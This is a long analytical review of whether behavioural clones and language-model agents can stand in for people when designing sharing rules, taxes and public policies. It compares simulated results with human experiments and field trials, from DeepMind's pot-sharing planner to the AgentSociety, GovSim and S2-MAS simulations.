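Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, measured how much worse clones predict people as the rule changes. They returned to the pot-sharing game and ran the loop seven times, starting from a planner with random settings and using no hand-written rules. In each cycle, new groups played two games under the same planner and voted for the one they preferred, so the votes could differ only because the players had behaved differently. They trained clones on these choices and votes, then trained the planner to win the clones' votes against a copy of itself.

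After seven cycles the rule won 54.3% of votes against paying by share of endowment, almost the same as the 54.5% in the earlier study, and the planner needed about a quarter as many recorded games. With fewer voters, however, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The planner had also arrived at a similar rule, with little reward for players who gave a small part of their coins. Because the two searches started from different points, this similarity makes it less likely that the rule is an accident of one set of clones.

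Old clones became worse at predicting people. On the recordings from the fourth cycle, clones trained on only the first two cycles had a prediction error 23.3% higher than clones trained on all four. For clones trained on three cycles, the error was 13.8% higher. Balaguer and colleagues attribute this to people changing their behaviour as the rule changed. That is probably mostly right, but they also enlarged the clones' networks in the fourth cycle, and the newest clones were trained on the same games they were predicting. These two differences may explain some of the gap.

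Even this small rule change in a simple game made a noticeable difference to the clones within two cycles. A government that built clones of taxpayers from past records and used them to optimise a very different tax would be relying on first-generation clones, without the later cycles that corrected the errors here.

### The same game on both sides

These experiments show that a rule can transfer from clones to people when almost nothing else changes. The recorded players and the test players came from the same kind of crowdsourcing website, mostly lived in Britain or the United States, and played the same game for similar sums (up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes in the vote study). The individuals changed between training and testing, and in the more demanding tests the rule did too.

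Researchers in both studies varied the game a little. In the vote study, the clone-trained rule won a majority against every rival in groups where the other three players had 6 or 8 coins each, although the recordings included no such groups. In the common-pool study, Koster and colleagues changed the pool's size and growth rate, and the planner still did well when they increased either one. But they tested this only on clones, and they acknowledge that the result depends on the clones behaving as people would in a game no one had played.

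Several differences between the games and a society could matter even if the clones were perfect. Players became rich or poor by chance, while many wealthy people believe they have earned their money and may resist a rule that disregards this. In the vote study, players learned each rule from experience, and Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes act differently when a rule is described to them, as a law would be. The players also did not know which referee was a program, and might have preferred a human one if they had.

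Tacchetti and colleagues are cautious, although seven of the nine work for Google DeepMind and own Google shares. They describe the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and say that models of human behaviour can perform quite poorly outside their training data. Clones will fail to predict a sudden shift from one stable pattern to another. The paper's example is the telephone, which spread suddenly once enough people had one. Clones trained on data from before then would forecast continued slow growth. A new sharing rule could trigger a similar shift in a community, for better or worse.

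Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people may play strategically. In the experiments, nobody gained by misleading the planner, because players met it for half an hour and then left. Citizens who knew a government was recording their choices to design the next tax could change their behaviour to get a better one. A wealthy group might, for instance, cut its reported income for two years so that clones trained on the records would react strongly to any tax on the rich. The researchers say neither the finished rule nor the design process is guaranteed to resist such tactics.

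The loop has another drawback outside a laboratory, because each cycle puts real people under an unfinished rule. *HCMD-zero* began with random sharing, which did little harm when a few coins were at stake, but no government could start by setting taxes at random. Balaguer and colleagues therefore limit their method to settings where it is safe to experiment, and suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance or starting from a rule trained in simulation. Koster and colleagues propose trying the approach on auctions, recommendation algorithms, amusement park queues and rewards for contributing to online communities. These would be good next tests because the operators already have records of how people behave and can withdraw a bad rule the next day, and because people take part for their own reasons rather than for an experimenter's money.

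## How closely do language-model agents behave like people in experiments?

The clones in DeepMind's experiments learned from people who had played the same game. Language models usually lack such training, so researchers check them by repeating experiments already done with people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test using a networked Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses between cooperating with their neighbours and exploiting them. Cooperation in the simulated groups followed much the same course as in the human ones, but individual agents behaved quite differently from individual people.

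### Similar totals from different players

In the human experiment, one group played on a grid of 625 positions, where everyone had four neighbours. Another played on an irregular network of 604 positions, where players had between 2 and 16. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. A player earned 7 points from a neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if only the player defected, and nothing otherwise. Defecting therefore never earned a player less than cooperating, and on the grid it earned 40 points rather than 28 if all four neighbours cooperated. But if everyone defected, nobody earned anything. People's cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off at a similar height on both networks, although theorists had expected more cooperation on the irregular one.

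Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced every person with a language-model agent and kept the networks and payoffs the same. Each agent read what its neighbours had done and earned in the last round, then chose again. On the grid, the researchers tried nine open-weight models, which cooperated to very different degrees. Llama 4 came closest to people, and the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its match on the grid is therefore partly a result of how it was selected, much as Artificial Anasazi matched the history its builders had tuned it to. The irregular network was a fairer test but not a demanding one, because people had cooperated about as much there as on the grid.

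Llama 4's cooperation also fell early and then levelled off. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Setting | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Irregular network | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Grid, new neighbours every round | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
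| Irregular network, new neighbours every round | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

Chance alone makes players differ a little. If identical players cooperated with a probability of 0.291 in every round, as if they were tossing a biased coin, then over 50 rounds, say, the standard deviation between them would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.291 \times 0.709}{50}} \approx 0.064$$

The standard deviation among agents on the grid was 0.069, hardly more than identical coin-tossers would produce. People's standard deviation was about two and a half times what coin-tossing would give. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues nevertheless infer that coin-tossing can largely explain the variety among people, because coin-tossers on the grid came about as close to the human spread as the best simulation did. That comparison seems to show instead that the best simulation matched the human spread no better than identical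 coin-tossers did.

Individual differences matter to anyone who designs an institution. Suppose an organiser plans to send a mediator to every player who cooperates in fewer than 15% of rounds. If cooperation rates are roughly bell-shaped among both people and agents, about 62 of the 625 people on the grid would need a mediator, but only about 13 of the agents would. An organiser who relied on the simulation would hire about a fifth of the mediators needed.

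The agents also followed different rules from people. In conditional cooperation, a player's willingness to cooperate depends on how many neighbours cooperated in the last round. On the grid, the agents' probability of cooperating typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points after the player had cooperated in the previous round and about 24 points after it had defected. After defecting, the agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Some people in the original experiment may have played at random, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with programs that chose randomly, which cut the larger gap to about 26 points. The value of hiring a player who always gives, as in the earlier public goods example, depends on how other players respond to cooperation.

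Language-model agents can differ from people without being more rational. In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025), Gao, Lee and colleagues had models play the earlier game of naming a number from 11 to 20. Naming $x$ earns $x$ points plus 20 times the chance that the opponent names $x+1$. Naming 20 always earns 20, so in equilibrium every other number in use must also earn 20 on average. For 19 to do so, the opponent must name 20 with probability 1/20, and for 18 to do so, the opponent must name 19 with probability 2/20. Equilibrium players therefore name 19 or 20 only 15% of the time. The models almost always named 19 or 20, while people's median choice was 17, so people played much closer to equilibrium.

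### Copies of particular people

One way to make agents less uniform is to base each on a real person. A digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about one person and told to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins with GPT-4.1 from people's answers to more than 500 questions covering personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. In all, 1,784 people took part, and their twins answered the same questions.

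| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Nearly all the twins' accuracy came from the model's general knowledge of how people answer. The 500 questions did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins that give higher answers belong to the people who do, but it was still weak. The twins' average answer missed the people's average by 0.352 standard deviations. The average of $n$ randomly chosen people typically misses by $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard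 deviations, so a researcher could have done about as well by asking eight people.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models but found none better overall. The study appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*. A Science News report by Gupta (2026), *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, seems to cover it too.

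The most encouraging result for twins, which are agents built to imitate particular people, comes from agents based on interviews with 1,052 Americans. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) now reports results from a rerun on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Agents that knew only a person's demographics gave the same answer as that person on 60.4% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Always picking the most common answer scores 59.3%. Two-hour interviews raised accuracy to 69.4%, and adding the person's other survey answers raised it to 72.8%. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the most accurate agents covered about two thirds of the distance from the most-common-answer score to that limit.

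Park and colleagues' agents probably did better than Peng's because the information they were given was more closely related to the questions. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Using interviews this way is legitimate, but it suggests that twins will be weakest on new questions, including most questions about rules nobody has lived under.

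The same agents predicted people's choices no better than simpler methods did when real money was involved. Park and colleagues had people and agents play five economic games, including a public goods game and a Prisoner's Dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents given interviews and survey answers missed the person's choice by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for agents given only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average human choice for everyone. People's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The agents' choices leaned too far towards whatever earned the most. For advice on taxes or sharing rules, this failure matters more than the success on the survey, because such rules work through choices about money.

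Twins can also mislead planners about public support. In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins were more willing than the people they modelled to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone, and more favourable to government regulation of fees. They were also more accurate for richer and better-educated people. This accuracy gap has shrunk in newer work. Park and colleagues found that with interviews and survey answers, the gaps in accuracy by education and income were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people in those groups answered.

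### Predicting the effect of a change

Agents that misjudge the level of a behaviour may still correctly predict how it changes when a rule changes, which is what a planner needs to know. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in the 70 American survey experiments mentioned earlier. The model read a participant's profile and the text that one experimental group had seen, then predicted that person's answers. The predicted treatment effect was the difference between the average predictions for two groups. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85 (the 0.91 quoted earlier includes an adjustment for measurement error).

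*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the successor to this work, appeared in *Nature* and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies that were not public before the model's training ended, and for several open-weight models. The paper also covers 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. Correlations were lower there, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

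The predicted effects were also too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology. A correlation does not reflect this error. If three leaflets raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. As with the two sharing rules, the ranking is right, but a decision that weighs each option's effect against its cost may be wrong.

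Park and colleagues found more severe inflation in five published experiments that they ran on both their participants and their agents. Agents given only demographics overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and agents given interviews and survey answers by 4.9. They measured an effect as the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation, so agents who differ too little from one another will inflate it. This can't be the main cause, though, because the demographic agents' standard deviation on the survey questions was 70% of people's, which would inflate an effect by a factor of only 1.4. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.92, but with only five experiments the 95% interval, by the usual formula, runs from about 0.2 to 0.99.

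The strongest positive result comes from models that forecast treatment effects directly, without simulating participants. In Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, models made these forecasts from the plans that economists had registered for their experiments. Vivalt used only results that first became public after a model's training data ended, and the models had no internet access. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average error 0.098. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for a forecast of no effect and 0.035 for one that used the average effect in the other papers.

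For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people choose, a standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the median error is about 2.7 points and the average error 4.9. This is accurate enough to tell a large effect from a negligible one, but not always to choose between two similar policies. The forecasts were only slightly too large: real effects rose by about 0.86 for each 1.0 that Astra forecast. A model asked to forecast an effect can draw on what it knows about the usual size of effects, which a model playing one participant at a time cannot easily do.

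Vivalt chose experiments with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast, and a few papers with surprising results accounted for most of the squared error. Astra's lead over earlier models was also small. On the same 862 questions, GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error of 0.030, while Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Astra were all between 0.021 and 0.024. Above all, a good direct forecast doesn't show that a society of agents would behave like people, because the model predicted the results without simulating such a society.

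*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) reports a far less favourable result. It tested simulated participants on two field experiments about COVID-19 vaccination, in Sweden and rural Ghana. Both experiments used official records of who had been vaccinated, so they measured behaviour rather than stated intentions. A payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination in Sweden by 4.7 percentage points, and a small cash payment in Ghana raised it by 13.3. The simulated participants ran on GPT-4o and four open-weight models from the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. Without training on data from the experiments, the models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their estimated effects varied widely in size and sign.

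Two models appeared to succeed. GPT-4o put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, and Qwen3 32B came within 3 points of the effect of the small payment in Ghana. But both models finished training after the results were public. The experiments were also too small to identify a good model with any confidence. Only two of the eight effects differed significantly from zero, and in Ghana chance alone could produce a typical error of 14 points. The experiments could still identify bad models, most of which failed by a wide margin in Sweden.

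Batistoni's and Vivalt's results seem to conflict, but the two studies used different methods and models. Predicting real behaviour can't be the whole difficulty, since Vivalt's questions included whether visitors to a shop bought anything. The two studies don't show how much better GPT-6 Astra would do as a simulated villager.

Two earlier results fall in between. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but accuracy was lower for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer*, a study of automated interviewing, cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. Interactions are common in institutions. For example,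 the effect of a higher tax rate depends on how strictly the government checks returns.

### Four explanations and their tests

Some of the successes may come from memory of published results. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with an option that someone has preselected for them. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new one that the researchers designed. Researchers can check for memory by pairing a famous experiment with an unpublished one that works in the same way, or by using results from after the model's training, as Vivalt did. She excluded papers whose findings were already public, and found that the models did recall some of those results.

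Other attempts to rule out memory have been less conclusive. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had their agents choose between "green" and "brown" instead of "cooperate" and "defect", but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. Having an experiment in its training data also doesn't guarantee that a model will match the results. Batistoni and colleagues found the Swedish experiment in OLMo 2's public training data, yet OLMo 2 failed to reproduce the results.

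In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Such uniformity among agents may come from the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. This training favours answers that people like to receive, which can push the model towards a few safe responses. A direct test would ask a model the same questions before and after the training. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did something similar by including versions of Llama that outsiders had altered to weaken the training's effects. Cooperation changed noticeably, but this didn't show whether the training had narrowed the differences between agents.

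Agents built on newer models can vary less than those built on older ones. Park and colleagues found that, given only demographics, agents on the older GPT-4o varied nearly as much as people, while those on Opus 5.5 had only 70% of the human standard deviation. Giving the Opus 5.5 agents interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%. Adding randomness is a poor substitute for such information, since agents still differed too little from one another when Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues varied the setting that controls how random each agent's choices are.

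A model may react to wording that should make no difference, which researchers can test by asking the same question in several forms. Giving the agents three different characters made no real difference to cooperation in the networked game, and Vivalt's forecasts barely changed with two other prompts. But Gao and colleagues found that the language of the prompt and the role they assigned to the model were among the causes of its failures in the number game.

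The other problem is that changing one detail in a prompt may also change what the model assumes about other things. In an experiment with people, the organiser assigns two tax rates at random, so those who face 60% are otherwise like those who face 20%. A language model has only the text, and may infer that a worker who pays 60% lives in a country with free universities and generous pensions. Its answer then mixes the effect of the tax with the effect of the imagined country. Peng and colleagues found that the twins tracked people less well when the question varied from person to person, which fits this explanation. To test for the problem, a researcher can describe the same public services in both prompts and add that a lottery set the rate. If the estimated effect changes a lot, the original estimate included more than the effect of the tax.

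Personas can also turn into stereotypes. In Batistoni and colleagues' simulations, three of the four open-weight models predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income, education and altruism, but the real participants showed little of this. Researchers can test for stereotyping by fitting the same regression to the simulated and real people and comparing the coefficients. Park and colleagues instead measured whether an agent agreed more with the person it simulated or with an agent given only that person's demographics. Agents given a short self-description agreed more with the demographic agent, by 15.6 percentage points, while those given interviews and survey answers agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points.

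More detail does not always help. Columbia University's DAPLab reports that richer descriptions of simulated people made their answers more progressive. The difference from Park and colleagues' results may arise because their participants described themselves, whereas one of DAPLab's papers concerns personas written by a language model. A planner who asks a model to invent 1,000 detailed citizens may therefore get a more left-leaning electorate than if the planner had listed only their ages and jobs.

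### Training on human choices

One way to make language models behave more like people is to train them further on records of human behaviour, much as DeepMind did with its clones but across many tasks at once. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a version of Llama on more than 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

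Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating the person, as Namazova and colleagues argued in a 2025 reply. When Centaur predicts a choice, it is given the person's real earlier choices, but in a simulation it has only its own. If players switch between cooperating and defecting once every ten rounds, a model that always predicts "the same as last time" is right about 90% of the time. In a simulation, that model would repeat its first choice forever, and a group of such simulated players would never show the decline in cooperation that people show. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicts well, but that the behaviour it generates on its own differs systematically from people's.

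Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for digital twins, and it did worse than GPT. They suggest that the cause may be the older Llama model underneath it, the format of their questions or the unfamiliar tasks. Batistoni and colleagues report that much smaller models, with about a billion parameters, achieve much of the accuracy of such systems after training on the same data. This accuracy may therefore come mostly from regularities within families of similar experiments. If so, it is weak evidence that these systems can predict how a new population would respond to a new rule.

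Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, offer better evidence that the training carries over. They trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and tested it on studies it had never seen. Its answers were 36% closer to the spread of human answers than they were before this training (another version of the paper gives 26%). But matching the spread of answers under each condition is different from predicting how answers change between conditions. In Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, predictors that used language models to read descriptions of experiments relied on accidental patterns in the data. They passed the standard checks but failed under new conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship.

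Batistoni and colleagues tried to overcome this by training one version of each open-weight model on data close to the target, from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. The Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points, but the four trained models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

In another version, the models learned from a pilot, a random fifth of the actual experiment. They got the vaccination rates about right, which would have counted as a success in many studies, but they had mostly copied the pilot, including its errors. In the Swedish pilot, the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, and the models predicted an increase of 1.6 to 2.8 points. Their predictions of the treatment effects were no better than a forecast that no treatment would work. This outcome fits the title of a 2026 paper, *Statistical realism is not evidence that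 LLMs can estimate treatment effects*.

In the Ghana pilot, the larger payment seemed to reduce vaccination by 6.9 points because the villages offered it happened to have lower vaccination rates. In the rest of the experiment, it raised vaccination by 11.2 points. The prompts named each village, and the models learned which villages had high rates instead of how people respond to money. They reproduced the pilot's effects in the villages they had seen, but mostly not in others.

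## Have governance rules tried out on language-model societies been checked against people?

A survey or a vaccination payment can be tested on people one at a time, but the effects of a community rule also depend on what members say to one another and how they react to each other's choices. Since 2024, researchers have tried out such rules on societies of language-model agents, but they have seldom tested the best-performing rule on people. When they have compared a simulation with human evidence, they have mostly checked whether an effect went in the same direction, and rarely whether it was the same size.

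### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a well-known early simulation of how language-model agents manage shared resources. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishing ends for good. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers fully every time and each agent catches 120 tons over 12 months, compared with 20 tons each if they empty the lake in the first month.

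More than half of the 15 language models exhausted their resource within two months on average. GPT-4o, the best of them, lasted the full year in 8 of 15 runs. When a selfish newcomer joined after three months, that number fell to 5. Chance could explain this drop, but the catches also became much less equal.

The agents could not set quotas, fine anyone or expel a member, so GovSim tests two very light institutions, a monthly discussion and a reminder added to each agent's memory. Without the discussion, the stronger models overused the resource by 22% more. Survival was about four months longer when agents were reminded that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount.

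Piatti and colleagues present the reminder as a form of moral reasoning, in which agents ask what would happen if everybody did the same. The reminder also tells agents the sustainable amount, and resources lasted longest with the models that were best at calculating this amount. It may therefore have helped mainly by sparing agents the calculation. People may need more than the right number. In the common-pool experiment described earlier, Koster's team told the groups under the proportional rule what share they could keep without draining the pool, and their earnings still fell from one game to the next. No comparable groups went without the advice, so it may still have helped a little.

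The benefit of discussion is more likely to transfer, because people in laboratory experiments also manage shared resources better when they can talk, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others found. But this means GovSim repeats a known result, which may have been in the models' training data. No people played GovSim in the 2024 study, though Piatti and colleagues call adding them a promising next step. Today's models would probably keep the fish from running out more often because they are better at arithmetic, but that wouldn't mean they behave more like fishermen.

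Punishment allows a sharper comparison because the experiment had already been run with people. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose repeatedly between two groups playing a public goods game. Members could pay to reward or punish each other in only one of the groups. Most people avoided that group at first, but eventually nearly everyone moved there and cooperated strongly. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues adapted this game for language models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Some models kept cooperation high, some let it decline, and some followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, did particularly badly. A researcher who tested only one model could have found the human result or its opposite, depending on the model.

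### A city of simulated residents

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, built a much richer world at Tsinghua University. Its agents have emotions, needs, jobs and friends, and they travel around a city, work, shop and send messages. The simulator can run 10,000 of them, though several of the policy experiments used between 200 and 1,000. Piao and colleagues compared rules or messages in three of these experiments:

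- **Online moderation.** Suspending accounts that repeatedly shared inflammatory messages limited their spread better than cutting the links along which the messages travelled. The human studies that Piao and colleagues cite concern how such messages spread, so they don't show which remedy works better.
- **Greener travel.** Six research teams designed campaigns for 200 simulated residents of Beijing. Campaigns that appealed to personal moral obligation generally reduced emissions more than those that told residents what others expected of them. Earlier human studies also found personal norms to be the strongest predictor of green behaviour, but six campaigns over two simulated days are a small test.
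- **Political argument.** When agents received only messages that opposed their views on gun control, 89% became more moderate. Piao and colleagues suggest such exposure as a way to reduce polarisation.

Evidence from people suggests the opposite about the last of these. In 2018, Bail and colleagues reported paying American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that shared messages from the opposing political side. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats did not change significantly. The two experiments differ, since reading a stream of posts is not the same as arguing about one issue. But the agents' readiness to be persuaded also fits the complaint that simulated people are too agreeable, and a platform that relied on the simulation could make polarisation worse.

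The best comparison with measured behaviour comes from a simulation of 1,000 residents of Columbia, South Carolina, as Hurricane Dorian approached in 2019. The number of trips they made each day fell and recovered much as it did in real location data, with some gaps at the peak. This is useful evidence that the agents react sensibly to bad weather, but the comparison did not involve a change in rules.

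### The basic-income result beside a real trial

AgentSociety's most prominent policy experiment gave $1,000 a month to every agent in a population with the demographics of Texas residents. Piao and colleagues introduced the payment at step 96 and compared the next 24 steps with a simulation without it. Consumption rose, and depression scores on a standard questionnaire fell. Piao and colleagues call this similar to the effect of a real programme in Texas and conclude that the similarity validates the simulation.

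The paper they cite, by Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), comes from a trial in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The paper covers spending and household finances. Miller and colleagues reported the effects on health separately, and Vivalt and colleagues reported the effects on work.

| Outcome | Simulated residents | People in the trial | How they compare |
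|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Rose | Rose by about $300 a month | Same direction, sizes not compared |
| Mental health | Depression fell | Improved in the first year, then the benefit disappeared | Same direction at first only |
| Hours of work | Not compared | Fell by one to two hours a week | Never compared |
| Physical health | Not compared | No detectable improvement | Never compared |
| Net worth | Not compared | Almost no change | Never compared |

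The match on spending is weak evidence for the simulation, because almost any simulated consumer spends more when it has more money, even one that always spends half of whatever comes in. In the trial, measured spending rose by about a third of the $950 difference between the two groups' payments. Agents that spent all of the extra money would have matched the direction of the effect but overstated its size threefold.

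Depression is a better test because the human result is less obvious. The simulation's 24 steps cover two years if each step is a month, as the monthly payment suggests. By the second year of the trial, Miller and colleagues could rule out even very small improvements in mental health. A simulation that showed a lasting improvement would have been wrong about the outcome a government might care about most.

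The comparison left out the effect on work, which matters to anyone who has to fund such a payment. The policies also differed, since the trial paid some poor people and the simulation paid everyone, including people who would probably spend a smaller share of the money. Paying everyone could raise prices and wages, but paying 1,000 people spread over two states could not. To check the agents against this trial, researchers would have to simulate it with the same kinds of people, the same $50 control group and the same three years. The version Piao and colleagues published in the journal *iFuture* in July 2026 still describes the simulator's results as aligned with real-world experiments.

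### How an emergency team used a simulation

The clearest case of officials acting on such a simulation comes from a university's emergency-preparedness team. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* describes 16 months of work with the team by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers first built 100 agents that spread rumours during a lockdown. The officials cared about rumours but doubted the simulation, which they couldn't check because much of the real communication would happen in private chats.

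The researchers switched to simulating an evacuation of the stadium during the annual graduation ceremony, which the officials could watch every year. The first version had 500 agents, all moving at the same speed. An official asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp. The next version had 3,000 agents, realistic seating and aisles, and volunteers who directed the crowd. In this version, congestion formed well before people reached the exits, which helped the officials decide where volunteers should stand. The officials used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers for the 2025 ceremony.

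At the ceremony, the researchers saw the worst congestion near the family seating, as students went to find their relatives. The simulation had left out family and friends, who made up more than half of those attending, so the volunteers had trained with recordings that missed the main source of congestion. The final version had nearly 13,000 agents, including families, and the officials judged that its non-emergency exit matched what they saw every year.

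The team then compared plans for severe weather and bomb threats. Moving the volunteers, which the officials had first wanted to try, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%. The university began a formal review of whether it could open the exit. The officials adopted two other proposals, to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones and to use different procedures for different emergencies.

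The researchers conclude that the simulation became useful because of how they developed it with the officials. The officials could check an ordinary case first, point out what was missing, and change the procedures it covered. They found it harder to act on ideas about bomb threats, because the police take command then. The study is good evidence about what makes officials use a simulation, but it doesn't show that the new procedures are safer, since it did not test them in an emergency or a drill.

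The officials also trusted the simulation more than their evidence justified. They had seen that the agents leave a graduation ceremony as people do, and they took this as a reason to believe its results for a bomb threat. But frightened people may behave quite differently from people looking for their parents. Similarly, agents that match people under one sharing rule may still react wrongly to another. A comparison with a conventional evacuation model, which the researchers leave for future work, would also help, because the northwest exit's advantage may come mostly from the stadium's layout rather than from the language model.

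### Rehearsing, generating hypotheses and forecasting

The evacuation project put one simulation to three uses, which need different amounts of evidence.

Volunteers watched recordings to prepare for the day. For this kind of rehearsal, people who know the place should recognise what they see, and the plan should still be safe if the simulation is wrong. The missing families show that even this modest standard can be hard to meet, but volunteers can notice an error on the day and adapt.

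The idea of opening the northwest exit is a hypothesis, which the university could test by opening the exit at the next ceremony and timing the crowd. A simulation can be a source of good ideas even if its agents are quite unlike people, as long as somebody tests the ideas afterwards. The main risk is wasted effort, which researchers can reduce by checking that an idea holds up with a different language model or prompt.

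The 23% figure is a forecast. To rely on it, the university would need evidence that the agents respond to a new exit as people do, for example that the simulation correctly predicted what happened when organisers opened or closed other exits. If the exit were expensive to build, the simulation would also need to predict the size of the effect correctly, not only its direction. Governments usually need forecasts for basic income, moderation rules and taxes, because they cannot easily try such policies briefly and then withdraw them.

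### Twelve million households

This requirement also applies to larger simulations. *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12 million households that each decided whether to buy something on credit. The price and the credit limit were both 20,000 yuan in one condition and 30,000 in the other. A small model trained on 2.9 million survey answers and related records made all 24 million choices in about four hours. Raising the price and the limit together increased average spending by 2,887 yuan and the share of households that defaulted on a loan by 1.7 percentage points.

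With 12 million households, chance has almost no effect on these averages. The remaining errors come from the model, and adding households does not reduce them. In a smaller version of the experiment, the same change raised spending by 17,148 yuan when the descriptions were in English, as they were in the full run, and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese. All 2.36 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase in both conditions. Li and colleagues say this simulated age pattern should be tested against real demand before anyone uses it for forecasting.

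The project also includes a check against people, which most such simulations lack. Li and colleagues forecast the 2018 spending of 1,060 real households around a Chinese income-tax cut. They filled in each household's earlier spending for the first eight months, and the models simulated only the last four. The table shows the average error per household and how much the simulated households changed their spending in response to the tax cut, which was worth 221 yuan on average over those months.

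| Forecasting method | Average error (yuan) | Change in spending due to the tax cut (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume spending stays the same | 52,421 | none |
| Perfectly rational households | 53,128 | +250 |
| Largest trained model | 51,312 | −904 |
| Medium trained model | 53,990 | +503 |
| Small trained model, as used for the 12 million | 72,430 | −2,006 |

The largest model had the smallest error, but it beat the assumption of unchanged spending by only 2%, and its average forecast was 19.7% too low. It also predicted that households would cut their spending by about four times what they gained from a tax cut. The small model, which made the choices for the 12 million households, had an error 38% larger than the error from assuming unchanged spending.

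Part of the problem may be that households could only spend whole thirty-seconds of their available money. For a household with 40,000 yuan, each step is worth 1,250 yuan, so a gain of 221 yuan can shift its spending by several times that amount. Whatever the cause, the model that best forecast how much people spent produced an implausible estimate of the policy's effect, and anyone choosing a model for policy advice by its forecasting error would have picked it.

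### Simulated customers and voters

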